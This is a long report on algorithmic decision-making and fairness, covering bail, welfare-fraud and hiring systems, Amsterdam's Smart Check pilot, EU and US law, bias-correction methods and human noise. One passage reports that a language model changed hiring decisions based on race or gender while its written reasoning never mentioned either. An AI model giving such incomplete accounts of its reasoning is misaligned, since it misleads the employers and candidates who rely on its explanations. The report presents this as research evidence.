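| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed score for kidney transplants | No |

The sepsis program came from Epic, a large health technology company. One measure of such a program is how often it gives a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. Epic claimed between 76 and 83 percent, but hospitals across the country had already begun using the program when a 2021 study found 63 percent.

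The Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 places. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the tool overstates the risk there and courts detain too many people. Local data could largely correct this. More accurate scores would also narrow the gaps in error rates between groups, and perfect prediction would eliminate them. But even a program that perfectly predicted the effects of past injustice could add to them.

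Suppose a risk score correctly gives two defendants a 30 percent chance of missing their court dates. One is forgetful, and a text message would reduce the risk to 5 percent. The other plans to leave the country. The judge needs to know how each defendant would respond to a reminder, bail or detention, and she can't learn that from a forecast of what happens under current practice. Some decisions can even make a forecast more likely to come true. For example, setting a higher bail can increase the likelihood of reoffending.

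The kidney example is less convincing. The proposed score favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant, so someone whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of getting a transplant. Wang and colleagues say this would discourage patients from looking after their kidneys, but few people would risk kidney failure for a better place in the queue.

The researchers chose the eight systems for their impact, so the results can't show how common each flaw is among all 47. Some of the evidence is circumstantial, partly because developers disclose so little. Most of the flaws can also affect human decisions. For example, a manager who hires by university grades has chosen a poor stand-in for the goal. In a later version of the paper, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that the concerns cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms". This claim is about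 whether the systems meet their developers' promises, so it doesn't require a comparison with human decisions.

The burden of proof should be lighter when a flag leads to help, as in Castro's example of free counselling. One of the eight systems helps colleges identify students who might drop out and offer them support, and a student it flags wrongly can refuse the offer.

Officials can apply the same burden before buying a system. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many American state leaders discuss how to introduce AI before establishing whether a particular system is appropriate.

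### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Netherlands began using a predictive program to look for fraud among benefit claimants. According to Wang and colleagues, it wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many because of incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse.

Parents who received childcare benefits had a formal right to object and then go to court. But if a parent couldn't account for even a small part of the year's childcare costs, the tax authority could demand the whole year's allowance back, and the highest administrative court upheld this practice until 2019. A parent missing a receipt for €300 could therefore owe €12,000, even if they could prove they had spent the other €11,700 on childcare. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

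An agency can also learn from appeals that something is wrong. Suppose a program wrongly accuses 100 families a month. If successful appeals expose the fault after three months, the program will have harmed 300 families, compared with 7,200 if nothing exposes it for six years. The agency's records would then list those 7,200 families as fraud cases, and a model trained on those records would flag similar families.

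The program was only part of the cause. Officials demanded the repayments, and judges allowed them to. A more accurate program would have led to fewer false accusations, but each family still falsely accused would have faced the same debt.

A working appeals process costs money, which is why Wang and colleagues say that it undercuts the promise of efficiency. Caseworkers who spend 20 minutes on each of 10,000 claims need about 3,300 hours. If a program replaces them, 5 percent of claimants appeal, and each appeal takes four hours, the appeals will take 2,000 hours, or 60 percent of the time saved. The agency's net saving will be about 1,300 hours.

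### European law in December 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

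The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because a company can have an employee sign whatever the program produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores and left lending decisions to banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the credit agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must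 weigh its interests against hers.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would remove the general ban on automated decisions, which allows only limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft from the member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 stays in force unless Parliament and the member states agree to amend it.

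A second law, the AI Act, sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. Developers will have to examine their data for bias and design systems that people can effectively oversee. Organisations using these systems will have to assign that oversight to trained staff with the authority to act. The Act also includes a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision.

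The requirements for developers and users do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and set 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could introduce a credit model before 2 December 2027 and not have to meet the requirements until it significantly changed the design.

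The regulation also makes bias easier to measure. Until now, the Act specifically permitted only developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The regulation extends this permission to organisations that use these systems and to those that develop or use other AI systems, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. These standards are meant to turn the law's general requirements into procedures a company can follow. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, is a draft. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the AI standards is continuing despite the postponement.

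### Whether human review works

Both European laws rely on people to catch a program's mistakes. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether admissions officers at a selective American university let arbitrary differences between equally accurate models affect their decisions. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests, and its officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, estimating from past decisions how likely the applicant was to be admitted.

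The researchers trained one model on applications from the previous year and another on the previous two years. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers would see. Officers didn't know which model it came from. The experiment was ethically possible because the models were about equally accurate, so nobody received a score from a model known to be worse.

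Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, officers admitted about 4.4 percent when they saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on decisions, and their data rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. But a one-point effect would be substantial at a university this selective, since it would raise an applicant's chance of admission from 4 to 5 percent.

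The paper's figures for larger disagreements give another reason for caution. Lee and colleagues report that the effect changed direction erratically as the two scores moved further apart, but they reversed the sign of the effect for cases in which the first model gave the higher score. Their published admission rates imply that when the scores differed by at least two points, officers admitted about 4.2 percent of applicants after seeing the higher score and 3.1 percent after seeing the lower. This is only a hint that the choice of model may have affected some decisions, because nobody planned the comparison in advance and the effect still doesn't grow steadily with the gap.

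Even if officers were unaffected, the experiment can't show why. They may have ignored the scores, or relied on them while discounting small differences. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, never used it as a cut-off, and gave officers essays and recommendation letters to read. A clerk who has a recommendation to approve and little other information might behave differently.

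The experiment didn't test whether officers notice when a score is wrong. Lee and colleagues describe related studies with mixed results. Staff screening child maltreatment reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation from 20 percent under the program alone to 9 percent. In another study of child welfare screening, workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

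Letting people overrule a program can correct its bias or add to it. Judges in Kentucky could depart from bail recommendations based on a risk score, and they did so to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring a program were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

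The child welfare workers could use information that the score left out, which may be why they did better. If so, requiring a human signature will achieve little unless the person signing has information besides the score. Ben Green found that governments have repeatedly used requirements for human oversight to justify introducing systems without fixing their underlying faults.

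## Attempts to build fair systems

People who review a program's decisions catch only some of its mistakes, so many designers try to correct the program itself. They can change the data it learns from, the goal they train it to meet, or the rule that turns its scores into decisions.

### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

Kamiran and Calders described a simple correction to the data in 2012. Normally each training file counts once. Reweighting makes some files count for more and others for less, until the label is equally common in every group. A file from group g with label y gets the weight

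w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y).

P(g) is the share of files that come from the group, P(y) is the share with the label, and P(g, y) is the share with both. The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose an agency has 100 old fraud investigations, 40 of people in group A and 60 of people in group B:

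| Files | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, "fraud" | 30 | 0.4 × 0.5/0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |
| Group A, "no fraud" | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5/0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| Group B, "fraud" | 20 | 0.6 × 0.5/0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, "no fraud" | 40 | 0.6 × 0.5/0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |

Reweighting changes the share of files labelled as fraud from 75 percent in group A and 33 percent in group B to 50 percent in each. This is a sensible correction if investigators were quicker to label group A's files as fraud, but if people in group A broke the rules more often, the program will learn from inaccurate data. In either case, the program may still flag the groups at different rates, because the facts it relies on may differ between them.

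A designer who changes the training goal adds a penalty for unfairness. Instead of minimising errors alone, the program minimises

error rate + λ × gap between groups,

where λ is a number the designer chooses. Suppose one model is wrong about 10 percent of people and has a gap of 20 points, while another is wrong about 12 percent and has a gap of 5 points. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.12 and 0.125, so the first model wins. If λ is 0.5, they are 0.20 and 0.145, and the second wins. The designer has to decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. In adversarial debiasing, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, the penalty comes from a second program that tries to guess each person's group from the first program's predictions. Every correct guess counts against the first program, which therefore learns to make predictions that reveal little about the group.

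Both methods require access to the training process, which an organisation that buys its software usually lacks. It can still change the decisions. Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 how to equalise error rates by giving each group its own threshold. Here is an invented example with 200 people in each group and scores that are calibrated in both:

| Score | Group A, outcome true | Group A, outcome false | Group B, outcome true | Group B, outcome false |
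|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 50 | 150 |

If the agency flags everyone with a score of 0.5 or more, the false positive rate is 40 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. The false negative rate is 20 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. Raising group A's threshold to 0.75 brings its false positive rate down to 20 percent and its false negative rate up to 40 percent, so both match group B's. But the agency no longer flags the 40 people in group A who score 0.5, while it still flags the 60 people in group B with the same score and the same risk.

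Real scores rarely align this well, so software often has to decide some cases at random to make the rates match. This brings back the arbitrariness that other designers try to remove.

### Where changing the thresholds does harm

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, published in September 2026, reports how one widely used threshold tool performed in eight evaluations. The data covered criminal justice, incomes, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and school grades, and two of the evaluations used the same law school records. Each evaluation applied the tool to two or three types of model and measured the largest difference in selection rates between any two groups.

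The tool narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps that started above 20 percentage points and widened 3 of the 4 that started below 5. The best results came from the law school data, where a gap in predicted bar exam pass rates shrank from 35 points to 3. In the farm loan data, one model's gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. When the tool was set to equalize error rates instead, that model's gap in error rates grew from 7 to 18 points.

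The evidence that correction harms systems that are already nearly fair is weak, because two of the three bad results came from the farm loan data, where the groups were types of business, such as partnerships and corporations, rather than races or sexes. The failures in the other 14 cases mostly came from measurement. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and changing one or two decisions about a group that small can produce a very large gap. When groups of fewer than 30 people were left out, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. In the last case, it had chosen its thresholds using records that the model had nearly memorised, and choosing them on fresh records reversed the result.

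The harm in the consumer loan data is subtler. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction the two rates were almost equal, but only because the share predicted to default had risen from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every income group, while 20 percent of borrowers actually defaulted. A lender that acted on these predictions would refuse far more poor borrowers than before, yet an auditor who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the correction had worked. The fairness requirement may not explain the whole increase, since the tool also optimized a different measure of accuracy from the original model.

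The loss in accuracy varied just as much. On the law school data, three models reduced the gap by nearly the same amount, but one lost 1 percentage point of accuracy and another lost 16.

A correction that works at launch can also stop working later. In *Q&A* (Livingston, 2026), Penn State researcher Jing Tian compares fairness to cybersecurity, which nobody expects to achieve with a single inspection. She proposes that software monitor for new disparities while people decide which ones matter and approve any changes. In Amsterdam, a system went wrong soon after the city corrected it.

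### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen applications for welfare benefits. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project, and their main account is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

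Unusually for a fraud program, Smart Check was meant to keep people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). Anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay it back. Caseworkers already picked out suspicious applications, but more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to flag fewer people and be right more often. The city projected that it would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

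Officials chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each fact contributed to a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

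The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Officials also presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, and met its members twice more. In March 2022 the council called for the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that carries the city's own account, the council objected that the model used discriminatory variables such as year of birth, that it processed a great deal of personal data to find a few irregularities, and that the public had no democratic control over it. The designers removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Elected city councillors heard about it only in March 2023, the month the city had set for the pilot to begin.

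### The first tests and the correction

Before using Smart Check on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch nationality | Other nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
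| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants without Dutch nationality were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged by that measure, and 70 percent more likely by the false positive rate in the last row. The figures differ because the checks found more of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating (60 percent against 47), so a smaller share of them were from innocent people. Equalising the city's measure would therefore not have protected innocent people equally. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of each group, an innocent applicant without Dutch nationality would have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for an innocent Dutch applicant.

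The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women, although its data did not include nationality or gender. The city had tested its caseworkers too, and found that they tended to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training files. Among applications labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among the rest. This almost eliminated the gap between the two groups in the city's chosen measure. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had tried to correct only one kind of bias, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and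 other applicants grew.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reappeared, mostly in the opposite direction. Women were 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The city had found the same pattern in its caseworkers' decisions.

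The journalists and the city disagree about how well the model performed overall. The journalists found that it flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. The city reported that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists published the counts behind their conclusion, but the city's summary doesn't include any. Comparison was also difficult because Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so officials had no separate caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's.

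Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

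### Why Smart Check failed

Some of the failure was statistical and easy to repair. More than half of the training files carried the label "worth investigating", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the city's beneficiaries. A program trained on such files will overestimate everyone's risk. If exactly half of the files had carried the label, the true share were 7 percent and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to odds of

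(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9 percent. Lighthouse Reports conclude that a higher threshold could easily have reduced the excess flags. The conflict between measures of fairness was also statistical, but no threshold could have removed it while the groups' base rates differed.

The bias in the pilot is harder to explain, partly because 1,600 applications are too few to measure it well. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11 percent of the women and 9 percent of the men. The rate for women would be 22 percent higher, but the margin of error on the two-point difference is about three points either way, so chance alone could have produced it. De Koning's extra year would have cut that margin roughly in half. The reversal by nationality may not be due to chance alone, since Lighthouse Reports describe the gap in the pilot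 as substantial. The city had set its weights using old files, and those weights may have overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023.

More data would not have answered objections to the pilot's purpose. The Participation Council argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. By that figure, the pilot scored about 1,550 honest people to find about 50 dishonest ones. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that the city could legitimately judge people's future behaviour from data about the past. He also warned that a model corrected for nationality might still mistreat migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He asked why the city didn't build a program to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

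The bias continued after the pilot ended because the city went back to its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thinks that many of de Zwart's criticisms apply to the caseworkers as well. This is a fair point against anyone who objected only to the model's error rates, but not against the Participation Council, whose member Anke van der Vliet said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

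### How hiring bias in language models has changed

Language models raise different problems for designers. No one selects a small set of inputs for them, and their developers replace them every few months, so a bias found in one version may be absent or reversed in the next.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For about 6,000 real job advertisements, they wrote pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. They prompted each model, at its least random setting, for a yes-or-no decision on whether to call each applicant. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, the rate of yes decisions was 2.1 percentage points higher for applicants with typically white names. This gap was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points Kline, Rose and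 Walters had found in a similar experiment on large American companies.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though the evidence for two of them was weak. The results for gender were similar, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men and most later models favouring women by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no measurable racial or gender bias. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when training models not to favour white applicants, and have since moved towards neutrality. This is plausible for OpenAI's models, but the panel included only one model from 2023, and the researchers did not test the training itself.

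As with the writing styles in Priest's study, the average gap understates how many decisions changed. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 15 percent of pairs, favouring the Black name in about 9 percent and the white name in 6. Even the most consistent of the newer models changed its answer in 2.3 percent of pairs when only the name changed.

Other tests make it hard to say that newer models simply favour disadvantaged groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, a study from May 2026, finds an advantage for female and Black candidates but a penalty for disabled ones.<br>

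As its title indicates, that study links the pattern to alignment, the later stage of training meant to make models behave as their developers intend. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man, but recommended paying her less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to him.

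The direction of bias may also depend on the country. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes tests of 18 models on anonymised CVs set in Singapore. The models could still infer ethnicity from the languages a person spoke and gender from hobbies. CVs that suggested a Chinese or white man did better than those that suggested a Malay or Indian woman. Asking the models to give reasons did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increased it.

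The way researchers ask the question matters too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Switching between rating and ranking applicants made about as much difference as changing the names. Small biases are even harder to detect in newer models such as GPT-6 Luna, whose scores Ul Haq and colleagues found to vary from run to run.

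### Instructions and internal edits

The easiest way to try to make a model fairer is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple tests, where the model received little more than a CV, the instructions reduced bias almost to zero.

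They stopped working when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. The gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B, while GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Every bias that appeared favoured Black and female candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

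For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer that relied on these explanations as evidence of fairness would have missed the bias.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups, and the difference between the averages, after rescaling, gave a direction u associated with race or gender. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. When the model read a new application, they replaced each activation v with

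v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. If one group averages 4 on this measure and the other averages 2, the edit sets everybody to 3 and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, even though the researchers had found the direction using different texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

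The method needs access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers could apply it only to four open models. An employer that rents a closed model can't use the method. The tests also covered only two races and two genders and usually left out detailed job descriptions. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact gaps may differ in current ones, but the finding about context is a reason for caution with newer results. Gao and colleagues gave each model the firm's name and location but no description of its culture or limit on how many people to accept. GPT-5.4-mini's clean result might not hold if those details were added.

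### Corrections under American law

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The disparate impact doctrine gives employers a reason to look for less discriminatory models.

The four-fifths rule is a rough test for disparate impact in employment, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of another's. The same percentage-point gap can pass or fail, depending on how many applicants are selected. If an employer's program favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, callback rates of 50 percent for white applicants and 47.9 percent for Black applicants would pass with a ratio of 96 percent, while rates of 10 and 7.9 percent would fail with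 a ratio of 79 percent. Passing would not defeat a disparate treatment claim by an applicant who could show that the program rejected her because of her name, although how courts will judge intent when a language model made the choice is unsettled.

Correcting a program's bias can itself be disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a screening program counts as an employment test, using different hiring thresholds for these groups is illegal.

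The law is less clear about corrections made earlier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well enough. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been unlawful. But the court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Reweighting data and choosing among models are easier to defend than separate thresholds because they happen at the design stage and every applicant then faces the same formula. A court could still object to the use of race in training. Editing a model's activations may be even easier to defend, because the purpose is to stop race from affecting the decision.

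Federal policy has since shifted against disparate impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. Neither step repealed the 1991 Act, which wrote disparate impact into employment law, so workers can still sue. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims on behalf of Black, female and older applicants against Workday, whose screening software many large companies use.

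Employers also have reason to worry about bias against white or male applicants. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to prove discrimination. A white or male applicant rejected by one of the models that favour Black or female names could rely on that ruling. Narayanan recalls Solon Barocas warning in 2017 that many fairness corrections might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people recognised this.

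### Corrections in real use

Narayanan found few cases in which an organisation discovered that a working system discriminated and then adequately fixed it. In one, British police changed a tool that estimated whether suspects would reoffend, because it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.

A better-documented example is the Variance Reduction System, which Facebook's parent company, Meta, built after a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing ads. An advertiser may aim an ad at everyone in a city, but Facebook's software selects who sees it, and it had been showing some housing ads disproportionately to people of one race or sex. The new system compares the people who have seen an ad with everyone eligible to see it, using estimates of race, and adjusts who sees it next.

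Imana and colleagues tested the system in 2025 and found that it reduced these differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. Narayanan adds that none of these repairs would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

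## How fair and consistent human decision makers are

An agency that rejects a flawed program, as Amsterdam did, still has to decide its cases, so it needs to know how well people decide them. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 12 of every 100 eligible claimants and a program wrongly refuses eight. Neither meets a strict standard of fairness, but keeping the caseworkers would deny benefits to four more of every 100 eligible claimants. However, the program may refuse some people whom a caseworker would have approved, and they would still have a complaint even though the program makes fewer errors overall.

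### Changing only the name

Discrimination by employers is hard to isolate because real job applicants differ in many ways. Field experiments avoid this problem by using invented applicants. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 CVs to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago, and randomly gave each CV a typically white or typically Black name. Employers called back 9.7 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.5 percent of those with Black names, or about one in 10 and one in 15. A stronger CV raised the callback rate by about 2.3 percentage points for white names but only 0.5 for Black names.

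Some of this gap may arise because employers also make assumptions about class based on names. The gap also varies widely between employers. In the later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters on large American companies, a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. Men and women received callbacks at about the same rate on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

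### Which official hears the case

When a court assigns cases more or less at random, its judges should see similar people on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the judges. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag examined American asylum decisions this way in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Some judges may have had stronger cases than others, but hardly enough to explain a gap that wide.

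Researchers can rule out differences between cases by giving every decision maker the same file. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit in *Noise* (2021), where "noise" means unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical. At one insurance company, they had underwriters set premiums for the same invented customers. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55 percent of their average, which is the gap between premiums of $9,500 and $16,700. Executives had expected about 10 percent.

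Judges varied about as much in a 1981 study that the book reanalyses, in which 208 federal judges sentenced 16 invented defendants. The average prison term was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same defendant. Part of the variation arose because some judges were harsher than others across the board. The rest arose because judges ranked the cases differently, so that one might be unusually severe on fraud and another on robbery. Each source had a standard deviation of 2.4 years, which gives a total of

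√(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4 years.

Correcting for each judge's general severity would remove only half of the variance. Some of the rest may be honest disagreement about what a crime deserves, but a defendant can't choose which judge's view applies to him.

The same person can also judge the same evidence differently at different times. When 72 fingerprint examiners saw the same pairs of prints again about seven months later, they changed roughly one in ten of their decisions.

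Guidelines can also reduce noise in human decisions. American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Crystal Yang found that differences between judges roughly doubled afterwards. A fair test of a program should therefore compare it with people using guidelines as well as people relying on their own judgment.

### Predicting who will return to court

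The best-known comparison of a program with judges concerns bail in New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk. They used boosted decision trees, the same general type of model as Rotterdam's, and included each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

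Judges released about 74 percent of the defendants, and 15 percent of those released missed court. But nobody can know whether the defendants they jailed would have turned up. Suppose a judge jailed a man because he was drunk and abusive at the hearing, which his file doesn't mention. A researcher who assumes he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files will underestimate his risk and think the judge made a mistake.

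The researchers got around this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. In a simplified example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge with a similar caseload releases 80, and 15 miss court. The program then jails the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten missed court, 12 missed appearances remain. That is three fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people jailed. Every outcome is known because the lenient judge released all 90. In the real data, the program also chose better than the stricter judges.

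This method can't show what would happen if the program made every decision, so the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar files. In the simulation, the program could reduce missed appearances by 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing missed appearances. New arrests also fell, including those for violent crimes.

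Much of the gain came from the riskiest defendants. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent whom the program rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released missed court. Judges were also inconsistent by their own standards. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, and releasing people according to its predictions worked better than the judges' actual decisions. Judges evidently did worse when they departed from their usual practice.

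The racial effects depended on what the designers asked for:

| Who decides whom to jail | Black share of those jailed | Fall in missed appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 57% | – |
| Program, by risk alone | 60% | 24.7% |
| Program, keeping the judges' racial mix | 57% | 24.6% |
| Program, jailing each racial group at the same rate | 49% | 23.0% |

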